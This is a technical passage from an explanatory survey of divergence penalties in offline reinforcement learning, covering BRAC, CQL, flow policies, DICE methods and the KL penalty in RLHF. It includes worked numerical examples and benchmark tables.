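The learner never improves on the behaviour policy here, and reducing λ from 2 to 0.5 turns a small loss into a nearly total one. The odds of B against A start at 1 to 99 and the formula multiplies them by exp(5/λ), so B becomes the more likely action when λ falls below 5/ln 99, about 1.09. Making B ten times rarer would lower this threshold only to 0.72, while doubling the estimated gap in value between the actions would double it. A KL penalty is therefore much more sensitive to the size of a value error than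 to the rarity of the action.

If B really were worth 10, the policies would be the same, and at λ = 2 the learner would earn 5.55 when it could have earned 10. The penalty limits real improvements and false ones equally, so the best λ depends on how reliable the value estimates are.

### Imposing the penalty

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) puts many of these methods into one framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). An actor-critic method alternates between training a critic network, which estimates Q, and an actor network, which is the policy. BRAC subtracts a divergence between the policy and β from the actor's objective. It can also subtract the divergence at s′ from the critic's target, so that an action loses value if it leads to states where the learner will later depart from the data. Because β is usually unknown, most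 versions clone it first.

The experiments used four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. The unpenalised learner worked only on HalfCheetah. Penalties based on KL and two other measures of difference gave similar results, all much better than the behaviour policy. Penalising the critic's target as well was slightly better, but more sensitive to its settings.

Wu and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by testing policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner cannot do. They also checked whether the learned values could guide the choice, but these predicted real performance poorly. In the two-action example, choosing the λ with the highest estimated value would give 0.5, the worst setting in the table.

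Advantage-weighted regression uses the reweighting formula directly. It clones the recorded actions but weights each by exp(advantage/λ), so the policy learns mostly from actions that turned out well. This amounts to minimising forward KL from π\* to the learner. The policy update needs values only for recorded actions, but a few examples can dominate it. In the two-action example at λ = 1, a single recorded B has as much weight as 148 recorded As.

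*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC, a still simpler method that adds the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one to the actor's loss. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, this term equals the behavior-cloning loss up to a scale factor and an additive constant, so it acts as a forward-KL penalty. The paper's own method, ReBRAC, applies such a penalty to both the actor and the critic.

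### Flow policies

A squared-error penalty, like squared-error cloning, pulls the policy toward the average of the different actions recorded in a state, so many recent methods use diffusion policies or the similar flow policies instead. A flow policy starts from random noise and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action. In training, the experimenter draws a noise point and a recorded action, picks a point on the line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action.

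Training such a policy to maximise Q requires passing gradients back through all the steps, which is slow and often unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by training the flow policy only to clone the data. A second network learns to produce an action from the same noise in one step. This network is trained to maximise Q minus a penalty on the squared distance between its action and the flow policy's.

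That penalty is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike KL, it accounts for how similar two actions are. If the data contain only a steering angle of 2.00 degrees, a policy that steers at 2.01 degrees incurs almost no penalty, but the KL divergence is infinite. This is an advantage only when similar actions have similar consequences, which may not be true at the edge of a cliff.

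Park and colleagues compared ten methods on 73 tasks. The table shows average scores for five groups, and higher is better. "Weighted flow" is advantage-weighted cloning with a flow policy, and "best-of-N flow" draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

| Task group | Cloning | ReBRAC | Weighted flow | Best-of-N flow | Flow Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
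| Large maze, four-legged robot | 11 | 81 | 6 | 28 | 79 |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 0 | 26 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 1 | 0 | 12 | 33 | 60 |
| Robot arm with two cubes | 2 | 12 | 5 | 14 | 29 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 0 | 14 | 1 | 25 | 17 |

Flow Q-learning did better than ReBRAC on the ball and cube tasks but worse in the giant maze, so a more expressive policy does not always help. Weighted cloning did badly even though it used the same architecture as flow Q-learning. Park and colleagues attribute this to how few examples carry much weight. Their own method, flow Q-learning, still needs its penalty tuned for each environment.

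*Value Flows* (2025) describes best-of-N selection as an implicit KL constraint. In the two-action example, B has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10 draws and about a 63% chance in 100, and the learner picks it whenever it appears. Drawing more actions therefore has a similar effect to lowering λ.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the computation that flow policies need. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that flow Q-learning already needs only one step to generate an action. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) also avoids the repeated steps during training, and keeps both the actor and the critic near the cloned flow policy. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a flow policy that can itself generate an action in one step.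 *Q-Flow* (2026) keeps a penalty based on the log-likelihood of the actions.

### Large value errors at small KL

A limit on KL restricts how much probability the learner can move, but not how wrong the value estimates can be for the actions that gain probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between two policies' average values in a state is at most the range of values there times √(KL/2). A KL of 0.02 therefore lets the learner move up to 10% of its probability. If it moves that much to actions whose values are overestimated by 1,000, the error adds 100 to its average estimated value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimated values of the learner and the behaviour policy can differ without limit, however small the KL is.

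They also prove that the learner's estimated value can rise in every round of training despite the penalty. They assume that the policy can always find a higher estimate to move towards, and that each round raises the estimates for the behaviour policy's actions by enough. Much of the result follows from the second assumption, which already requires values to rise. But without further precautions, the values did diverge on three of the six datasets they tested.

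BRAC+ also penalises the critic when its estimates change steeply with the action, and the penalty grows with the learner's KL divergence from the data. This stops the critic from predicting huge gains for small departures from the data, but it can also suppress correct extrapolation.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works on the values too, and puts no explicit penalty on the policy. It adds to the critic's loss a term that lowers Q for the actions the learner favours and raises it for the recorded ones. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, give the result of one round of training for a simple table of values:

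new Q(s,a) = the usual target − α[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1],

where α is the strength of the correction. Averaged over the learner's actions, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence between π and β. CQL therefore penalises departures from the data without having to clone β, and it punishes large probability ratios much more than a KL penalty does.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL, a standard benchmark of recorded data. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

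| Data | Cloning | BRAC | CQL | BRAC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one random or mediocre policy | 14.2 | 34.0 | 39.1 | 34.9 |
| From several policies | 35.9 | 28.9 | 65.6 | 76.3 |

BRAC did worse than cloning on data from several policies. On a one-legged hopping task with recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert, cloning scored 111.9, while the two versions of BRAC scored 1.9 and 0.8. BRAC+ scored 111.2, though Zhang and colleagues used different KL limits for different kinds of data.

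### When closeness blocks improvement

A penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy also causes problems when the data are mixed or poor. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among 100 actions, and the learner correctly estimates that one of them is better than the rest by 1. At λ = 1, the reweighting formula gives that action a probability of only 2.7%, so the learner still acts almost at random despite having identified the best action.

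A support constraint removes this obstacle by allowing any action that appears in the data, however rarely. In Kumar and colleagues' definition, the learner must give zero probability to every action that the behaviour policy takes with probability below a threshold ε. In the example, any threshold up to 1% would let the learner always take the best action.

Researchers have approximated the constraint in several ways:

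- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) draws candidate actions from a clone of the behaviour policy, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Kumar and colleagues found that it often did little better than cloning, and they class it as a constraint on closeness.
- BEAR, Kumar and colleagues' own method, compares small samples of the learner's actions and the data's using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure based on how similar the samples are. With only a few samples, MMD depends more on which actions are present than on how often each occurs.
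- SPOT, from *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), estimates how probable each action is under the behaviour policy and penalises improbable ones.
- *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) charges a fixed penalty outside the estimated support and nothing inside it.

The freedom is useful only if the estimates inside the support are accurate. In the earlier example with actions A and B, any threshold up to 1% would let the learner choose B every time and get a true value of 0. A threshold on probability also doesn't account for the amount of data. An action with a probability of 1% appears about 100 times in 10,000 visits to a state, but only about once in 100 visits, and one example is weak evidence of its value.

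Experimental results are mixed on whether MMD or KL works better. Kumar and colleagues found that MMD did better than KL on data from a mediocre policy, even after they tuned KL by hand. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately and found no consistent difference. They warn that KL looks worse than it is when run with settings chosen for MMD. In their runs, BEAR almost never met its own limit on MMD, so it acted as a strong penalty rather than a constraint. Zhang and colleagues found that KL did better than MMD, especially on mixed data, because a bell curve placed between two groups of recorded actions can have a low MMD even though no recorded actions lie between them.

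Singh and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement arises because staying close to the behaviour policy does most harm when that policy is consistent in some states and erratic in others. They built a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded moves nearly all head towards the goal in the hallways, where a mistake hits a wall, but are close to random in the rooms. No single penalty strength worked in both places. With a strong penalty, CQL and advantage-weighted regression copied the random moves and got stuck in the rooms, and with a weak one they hit walls in the hallways.

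ReDS modifies CQL so that it also lowers the values of actions that are common in the data but have poor estimated results. The learner can then ignore bad recorded behaviour in the rooms while staying close to the data in the hallways. It reached the goal 80% of the time. On larger mazes with erratic data, ReDS scored 73 against CQL's 55 in the medium maze and 53 against 42 in the large one. On data with a systematic bias towards certain routes, it scored about the same as CQL in the medium maze (74 against 73) and lower in the large one (45 against 50).

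BEAR scored 0 on all four of those datasets, but Singh and colleagues reused its D4RL settings without retuning them, so these scores are weak evidence about support constraints in general. They also measured how much the divergence from the data varied between states. Its standard deviation was 9 to 18 on their datasets, but only 2 on the corresponding D4RL data. Results on D4RL therefore give little indication of how these methods would handle recordings from many people.

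### Symmetric and adaptive divergences

Changing the divergence can also make a penalty less restrictive. The table shows how often the learner in the earlier example with actions A and B would take B, the overrated action, under four divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence here is the average of its two KL terms, which is half the sum in the derivation of GAIL.

| λ | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Jensen–Shannon |
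|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The strength of a given λ varies by divergence, so comparing values down a column is more informative than comparing them across a row. Under reverse KL, the learner goes from mostly A to almost entirely B, while under chi-squared the share of B rises slowly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so a large enough estimated gain always outweighs it.

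In *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present this permissiveness as an advantage. In their example, the data contain a better action only 2% of the time. A KL penalty gives that action a share of 0.063, while a Jensen–Shannon penalty gives it 0.905. The comparison assumes correct value estimates. If the rare action were overrated, Jensen–Shannon would do more damage than KL.

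Zhu and colleagues' practical algorithm behaves differently from the example. The best policy under a Jensen–Shannon penalty has no simple formula, so they approximate the penalty by the first term of a series, which is a multiple of chi-squared. In their two-action case, this approximation gives the better action a probability of only about 0.11. The symmetric divergence still affects how the algorithm fits its policy to the target. On a pen-manipulation task, the algorithm scored 174, against 152 for ReBRAC and 123 for TD3+BC, but ReBRAC did slightly better on a hammering task, 134 against 129. Zhu and colleagues tuned their own method and used published settings for the others.

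Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, adapt the penalty to the data. They join two divergences at a threshold density ratio and give each a weight. Training adjusts these weights according to how well the learned advantages agree with a clone of the behaviour policy. One version modifies implicit Q-learning, which estimates values without evaluating actions missing from the dataset, and another uses density ratios over visited states and actions.

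For most of their datasets, Wang and colleagues mixed recordings from two, four or ten policies of different skill, none of which acted randomly. The version based on implicit Q-learning improved the score by more than five points on four of 22 datasets, and never lowered it by more than five. They found no combination of divergences that worked best everywhere. On the hopping task with data from four policies, using KL on both sides of the threshold gave this version its highest score, 80.8, but the same choice made training diverge on a walking task.

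## Constraining the whole visitation distribution from a fixed dataset

An action-level penalty does not measure how often the learner visits each state. GAIL does, but only by running every new policy. An offline learner can't do that, so it has to constrain the new policy's state visits using a dataset that contains only visits from older policies.

Distribution correction estimation (DICE) methods avoid this problem by treating the visitation distribution as the unknown. The "correction" is the density ratio w = μ/ν. Later DICE methods find the best ratio from recorded data alone, then look for a policy that produces it.

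### From visits to values

The method of Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, chooses non-negative values μ(s,a) to maximise

the sum over s and a of μ(s,a) R(s,a) − λ × the average over the data of f(w(s,a)).

The subtracted average is an f-divergence between the learner's visits and the data's, and λ sets its strength.

Most choices of μ are impossible. In the toy example, a car cannot spend all its time on the highway, because it starts on the ramp. An achievable μ has to balance in every state s:

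the sum over a of μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ × the sum over s̄ and ā of T(s|s̄,ā) μ(s̄,ā),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side accounts for it by starts in s and arrivals from elsewhere. These flow constraints are also sufficient, because any μ that satisfies them is the visitation distribution of the policy μ(s,a)/μ(s).

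To enforce the constraints, we give each state a multiplier V(s) and add V(s) × (right side − left side) to the objective. In the arrivals term, each μ(s,a) is multiplied by γ times the expected V of the next state. Collecting everything that multiplies μ(s,a) gives

e(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × the expected V(s′) − V(s).

This has the form of an advantage, so the multipliers act as a value function. Writing μ as wν turns the whole objective into

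(1 − γ) × the average V over starting states + the average over the data of [w e − λ f(w)].

Every average is now over starting states or recorded steps, so no new visits are needed. With V fixed, each ratio can be optimised separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(w) = e/λ, so for KL the best ratio is

w = exp(e/λ − 1).

For half the chi-squared divergence, where f(w) = ½(w − 1)², it is

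w = max(0, 1 + e/λ).

Substituting this ratio back leaves a convex function of V, which gradient descent can minimise. Its derivative with respect to V(s) is the right side of the flow constraint minus the left side, with μ = wν. At the minimum the two sides are equal, so the solution is achievable. Weighted cloning then produces the policy by minimising the average of −w ln π(a|s) over the data.

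Earlier methods in this family needed more steps. *DualDICE* (2019) estimates the density ratio μ/ν between a fixed policy's visitation distribution μ and the data distribution ν. It trains a function x(s,a), whose residual δ is x(s,a) minus γ times the expected x at the next state and the policy's next action. The average of δ over μ equals (1 − γ) times the average x at the start, because the terms from successive steps cancel. *DualDICE* minimises half the average of δ² over the data minus this quantity, which equals the sum over s and a of ½νδ² − μδ. The minimum is at δ = μ/ν, so the trained function's residual gives the density ratio.

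AlgaeDICE and ValueDICE extended this idea to policy improvement and imitation. Yu, Yu and colleagues report in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* that both methods need a maximisation nested inside a minimisation, which is usually unstable in practice. OptiDICE's formula for w removes the inner maximisation.

### A worked case

In the toy example, drivers in the data wait on the ramp with probability one half at each step, and γ is 0.99. They spend 0.99% of their discounted time waiting, 0.99% merging and 98.02% on the highway. Suppose each step on the highway earns a reward of 1, and the penalty is half the chi-squared divergence with λ = 2.

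Minimising over V gives 98.02 for the ramp and 99.02 for the highway. The drivers' true expected totals are 98.02 and 100, so V is close to an ordinary value function. Merging earns nothing immediately but leads to the state with the higher V, and its e is 0.01, compared with −0.98 for waiting. The ratios are therefore 0.51 for waiting and 1.005 for both merging and staying on the highway. Multiplying by the data's shares gives 0.505% of the time waiting and 0.995% merging, so on the ramp the learner waits 34% of the time instead of 50%.

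Suppose a faulty proxy gives a reward of 1 for every step of waiting and nothing else. Without a penalty, the car would wait forever. The table shows the share of discounted time the car spends waiting, followed by its chance of waiting at each step on the ramp.

| λ | Half chi-squared: time waiting | Half chi-squared: chance of waiting | KL: time waiting | KL: chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
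| 1 | 2.0% | 67% | 2.6% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 75% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 84% | 35% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 92% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A car that waits with 92% probability still merges fairly soon, so it spends little of its time waiting. The last few percentage points affect that time much more, and a penalty on visits responds to them. Under KL, though, the car goes from merging fairly soon to blocking the ramp almost permanently as λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

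The dataset can come from a poor policy. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 300 trajectories of random movement through a grid of four rooms with three goals. The random policy's total return was 0.024, and the learned policy's was 0.086. Because the method solves for the visitation distribution, it could also optimise for a fair balance between the goals. The resulting policy had a total return of 0.082, split almost equally among the three goals.

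### Where the derivation meets real data

Large problems add two sources of error. One is that the formula for w needs the expected V(s′), but a dataset usually contains only one next state for each recorded step. Suppose an action leads to e = 2λ or e = −2λ with equal probability. The average e is zero, so under KL the exponential factor should be exp(0) = 1, but the average of exp(e/λ) over the two outcomes is 3.76. For a given V, the learner therefore puts too much weight on risky actions that happened to turn out well. Yu and colleagues accept this bias because their method performed well on standard benchmarks without a correction. Those benchmarks give limited evidence about environments where outcomes depend more on chance.

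Weighted cloning can also introduce errors. The optimised μ satisfies the flow constraints, but a neural network that only approximates the corresponding policy will visit somewhat different states, and its errors can compound as they do in ordinary cloning. With several agents, even an exact fit may fail. Suppose two robots carrying a table can both go left or both go right around a pillar, and the best solution takes each route half the time. If each robot clones its own actions separately, they will choose different directions half the time. *AlberDICE* (2023) shows that cloning each agent separately can produce an arbitrarily bad joint policy, with combinations of actions that the data never contained.

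### A few demonstrations and a large mixed dataset

A designer may have one expert demonstration and a million steps of mostly poor recordings. The demonstration is too little data to clone, and a learner that clones the recordings copies their bad behaviour. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* introduces SMODICE, which learns from both and needs only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions.

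Let μ_E(s) be the expert's distribution over states. Multiplying and dividing by ν(s) inside the logarithm gives

KL(μ(s) ‖ μ_E(s)) = the learner's average of ln[ν(s)/μ_E(s)] + KL(μ(s) ‖ ν(s)).

The KL over states is never larger than the KL over states and actions, so

KL(μ(s) ‖ μ_E(s)) ≤ the learner's average of ln[ν(s)/μ_E(s)] + KL(μ(s,a) ‖ ν(s,a)).

Minimising the right side is the OptiDICE problem with λ = 1 and a reward of ln[μ_E(s)/ν(s)]. This reward is high in states that are more common in the expert's visits than in the dataset. SMODICE estimates it by training a discriminator to separate expert states from dataset states. The estimate can be badly wrong in states unlike those in either set, but the KL term keeps the learner near the dataset, which guards against exploiting those errors. This guard matters more here than in GAIL, because SMODICE trains its discriminator only once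 and can't correct its mistakes in later rounds.

The guard can also penalize a learner for matching the expert. By the chain rule, the right side exceeds the true divergence by the average KL between the learner's actions and the dataset's. If only one recorded action in 20 matches the expert's, a perfect copy of a deterministic expert still incurs a penalty of ln 20, or about 3 nats. A policy that partly imitates the poor data may score better.

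SMODICE can use other divergences, and the inequality still holds if they are at least as large as KL. Most of its experiments use half the chi-squared divergence, which can be smaller than KL. For example, if two actions are equally common in the data and the learner always takes one of them, the KL is 0.69 but half the chi-squared divergence is 0.5. The ordinary chi-squared divergence is always at least as large as KL.

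For four simulated walking and running tasks, the SMODICE experiments used one expert trajectory with the actions removed. The offline dataset combined about a million steps of random behaviour with 100,000 to 200,000 expert steps. SMODICE came close to expert performance on all four tasks and did about as well as DemoDICE, a related method that also uses the expert's actions. When the experimenters set the learned reward to zero, the expert steps lost most of their extra weight and performance fell sharply, so the divergence alone doesn't explain the near-expert performance.

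An expert with a different body is a better test of the guard, because the learner cannot reproduce the expert's states exactly. The table shows how far each method's best score fell when the experimenters replaced the original expert. ORIL, which adapts GAIL to offline data, used the same kind of state discriminator as SMODICE but trained its policy with TD3+BC, whose penalty applies to actions. SAIL, another state-matching method, also used TD3+BC.

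| Replacement expert | SMODICE | SAIL | ORIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with half the torso length | 71% | 89% | 92% |
| Four-legged robot with shorter front legs | 3% | 7% | 42% |
| Moving point in place of a four-legged robot, in a maze | 30% | 51% | 73% |

The SMODICE paper attributes its advantage over ORIL to the constraint on visits. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint, because ORIL trains its policy and value estimates together, while SMODICE finishes training V before it trains the policy. In the maze, both rivals did better than SMODICE with the original expert, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters reversed half of the recorded maze trajectories.

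In *RLZero*, Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove the same inequality and use it to imitate videos. They take a model pretrained to output a policy for any reward and give it a reward based on the ratio of expert to dataset states. The formula that selects the policy includes this reward but not the KL term, so the method does not enforce the guard explicitly. A language model compared the resulting behaviour with the videos and rated RLZero above SMODICE in 80% of trials with a two-dimensional humanoid and all trials with a three-dimensional one. SMODICE scored higher on a numerical measure of state matching for three of the ten two-dimensional videos.

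### Relaxing the match to poor data

Yu and colleagues argue that a learner should not aim to match poor data exactly. An ordinary divergence is smallest when the learner reproduces the dataset, so it penalises even the optimal policy. Weakening the penalty reduces this bias but also lets the learner go where it has no data.

Their method, RelaxDICE, instead penalises only density ratios above a cap B. It replaces f(w) below B with the straight line f′(B)(w − 1) and shifts the curve above B by a constant so that the two join smoothly. The average of w over the data is always 1, so the line averages to zero and the whole penalty is zero if no ratio exceeds B. Above B, the penalty grows with f as usual.

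Suppose the data contain one expert step for every 20 random ones, and the random steps never reach the expert's states. A learner that imitates the expert perfectly then has a density ratio of 21, and its ordinary KL penalty is ln 21, about 3 nats. RelaxDICE applies no penalty if its cap on the ratio is 21 or more. The cap resembles a support constraint on actions, but it limits how much more often a situation can occur under the learner than in the data.

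The cap also permits exploits that stay below it. In the ramp example, a cap of 21 lets a car wait for up to 21% of its time without penalty, though the drivers wait for only 1%. RelaxDICE sets its cap from the largest expert-to-dataset ratios that its discriminator estimates, and the same discriminator supplies the reward. An error that makes some behaviour look more expert than it is can therefore raise both the reward and the cap. A variant, RelaxDICE-DRC, relies on the discriminator even more, because it reweights the dataset by the estimated ratio before measuring how far the learner departs from it.

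Yu and colleagues compared these methods with DemoDICE, which penalises KL divergence from the dataset's visitation distribution. Each task had one expert trajectory and a large dataset of mixed quality. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

| Task | Expert to random steps | Cloning the expert trajectory | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE-DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 to 5 | 17.8 | 70.9 | 74.6 | 73.6 |
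| Hopper | 1 to 20 | 17.8 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 to 5 | 0.9 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 to 20 | 0.9 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walking) | 1 to 5 | 8.5 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
| Walker2d | 1 to 20 | 8.5 | 39.8 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 1 to 5 | −8.3 | 77.9 | 91.9 | 89.0 |
| Ant | 1 to 20 | −8.3 | −5.3 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of 22 settings, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the hardest Walker2d data, the 95% intervals extend about 17 to 22 points either side of the average. The share of expert steps in the data affected scores more than the choice of method did, so relaxation does not replace coverage. RelaxDICE's clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning, which is useful because an offline learner cannot test hyperparameters in the environment.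 On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its scores stayed roughly level as the penalty's strength rose from 0.05 to 0.5, while DemoDICE's fell sharply.

### When the correction covers only actions

OptiDICE performed worse than other offline methods on large continuous tasks, and later versions improved on it by changing the gradient. V appears in e(s,a) at both s and s′. The later versions ignore the derivative through V(s′), which makes their update a semi-gradient. They also average V over all recorded states instead of only starting states. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the semi-gradient changes what the learned ratio means.

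They analyse a simple version called SemiDICE, in which a separate network Q(s,a) estimates R + γV(s′). With Q held fixed, V in state s is chosen to minimise

V(s) + the average over recorded actions of [w(Q − V) − λ f(w)],

where w again takes its best value. The derivative with respect to V(s) is 1 minus the average of w over the recorded actions in that state. Setting it to zero means that w must average 1 in every state, as a ratio of action probabilities does. The learned w is therefore π(a|s)/β(a|s). The factor μ(s)/ν(s), which compares how often each state comes up, is missing, and the flow constraints no longer hold.

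A method that began with a visitation-level penalty therefore ends up with an action-level one. Kim and colleagues show that SemiDICE approximately solves a problem in which the learner is penalized at every step for differing from β. Other semi-gradient methods have similar solutions. One finds a constant multiple of the action ratio, and another finds something between the action ratio and the visitation ratio.

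Weighted cloning still works, because multiplying all the weights in a state by the same factor doesn't change the best policy there. Full OptiDICE may give every action in a state a ratio of zero, which leaves the cloned policy nothing to learn from there. Making the ratios average 1 in every state prevents this, and Kim and colleagues suggest this is one reason why semi-gradient methods do better on large problems.

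However, evaluation does not work. Suppose a car always waits on the ramp, and each step of waiting costs 1. Its true average cost is 1. Its action ratio for waiting is 2, because drivers in the data wait half the time they are on the ramp. Waiting makes up 0.99% of the data, so the estimated cost is 2 × 0.0099, or about 0.02. The ratio corrects for the car's actions on the ramp but not for how much more time it spends there than the drivers did.

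This matters for a learner with a safety limit. *COptiDICE* (Lee et al., 2022) adds an upper limit on cost to the OptiDICE problem. Training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. If training used SemiDICE's estimate of the cost, the penalty could shrink to zero while the car blocked the ramp.

Kim and colleagues correct the estimate by recovering the missing factor. They hold the action ratios fixed and find the state ratio w(s) = μ(s)/ν(s) that satisfies the flow constraints. A fixed policy has only one visitation distribution, so only one w(s) is possible. Adding a convex function of w(s) does not change this solution, but it lets them use the same dual method as before. The full ratio is then w(s) times the action ratio. For the car that always waits, w(s) on the ramp is 50.5, so the full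 ratio for waiting is 101 and the estimated cost is 1, the correct value.

They tested the repair by estimating the discounted returns of policies trained with SemiDICE. The table shows root mean square errors, so lower is better.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the recovered state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| *DualDICE* | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

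The repaired method had the lowest error on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues think it beat *DualDICE* partly because it never evaluates a network on actions missing from the data.

Their method, CORSDICE, uses the repaired estimate to enforce cost limits. It stayed within the limit on all 38 simulated tasks. The table shows the average cost for each group of tasks, scaled so that the limit is 1.

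| Task group | COptiDICE: reward | COptiDICE: cost | CORSDICE: reward | CORSDICE: cost | Cloning safe trajectories: reward | Cloning safe trajectories: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.48 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.73 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

COptiDICE's average cost exceeded the limit in all three groups, even though its derivation keeps the flow constraints. A method can therefore use the right kind of ratio and still exceed the limit if it estimates that ratio inaccurately. Simply cloning the trajectories that met the limit kept the average cost below it in every group, but broke the limit on eight individual tasks and earned less reward on average than CORSDICE.

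## The KL penalty in language-model training

Estimating how often a learner visits each state is much easier when the learner is a language model that answers one prompt at a time. Each token only extends the text, so nothing in this environment is random or unknown, and the model directly outputs the probability of every token.

The data are demonstrations, meaning responses that people wrote to sample prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT, an early assistant model. The recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had three stages:

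1. Supervised fine-tuning trained a pretrained model to predict the demonstrators' responses to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model.

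The first stage is behavioural cloning, so it minimises forward KL from the demonstrations to the learner. The last stage uses reverse KL. It maximises the average of

r(x,y) − λ ln[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)],

where x is a prompt, y is the learner's response, r is the reward model's score and ρ is the reference policy, here a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

The penalty therefore ties the learner to a model of the demonstrations rather than to the demonstrations themselves. Reverse KL to the demonstrations would be infinite for any useful learner, because almost none of its responses appear in them word for word. The fine-tuned model gives every response some probability, which keeps the penalty finite, but any errors it makes about how demonstrators write become part of the penalty. InstructGPT's fine-tuned model fit held-out demonstrations best, as measured by loss, after one pass through the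 training demonstrations, but OpenAI trained it for 16 passes because the extra ones improved reward-model scores and human ratings.

OpenAI also tied the final InstructGPT models directly to data by training them to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. It did this to repair losses on standard language benchmarks that had appeared despite the KL penalty.

### One response as one action

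RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single action. The learner sees a prompt, writes a response and receives a score, and the episode ends. The learner doesn't influence which prompts it sees, so the state term in the chain rule is zero and a penalty on actions is also a penalty on visits. The trajectory KL has the same value because a trajectory is one prompt and one response.

This KL is a sum over steps, as it is for any trajectory. *DemoPSD* (2026) writes it as the expected sum of ln π − ln ρ over the tokens of the learner's own responses.

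The equivalence does not hold for conversations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a prompt could contain several earlier turns from recorded dialogues, and the learner wrote only the next response. In use, the earlier responses are the learner's own. If those responses tend to provoke arguments, the learner will encounter angry users more often than such users appear in the recorded prompts, and a penalty computed on those prompts will not account for the difference.

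The experimenter can instead let the learner hold the whole conversation and add up the log ratios over all its turns. As Shani and colleagues proved, that sum measures the KL between trajectories, which is an upper bound on the KL between visits but can be much larger. For example, a coding agent can reach the same set of files through many different sequences of commands. The trajectory KL counts every difference between the sequences, while a comparison of the resulting files would count none. A penalty on single responses counts too little, because it leaves out how one command changes the situations the agent faces later.

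### One training step

With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the learner write a response to each.
2. Run the reward model to get one score per response.
3. Run the reference policy over the same responses and record ln π − ln ρ for every token.
4. Subtract λ times this log ratio from each token's reward, and add the score to the reward of the last token. *Safe RLHF* (2023) sets out this arrangement.
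5. Raise the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lower the others. PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the learner wrote the batch.

Suppose a response has three tokens. The learner gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and the reference policy gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1. The log ratios are 0.69, 0 and 2.08, which add up to 2.77. If the response's score is 1.2 and λ is 0.02, its reward after the penalty is 1.2 − 0.02 × 2.77, or about 1.14.

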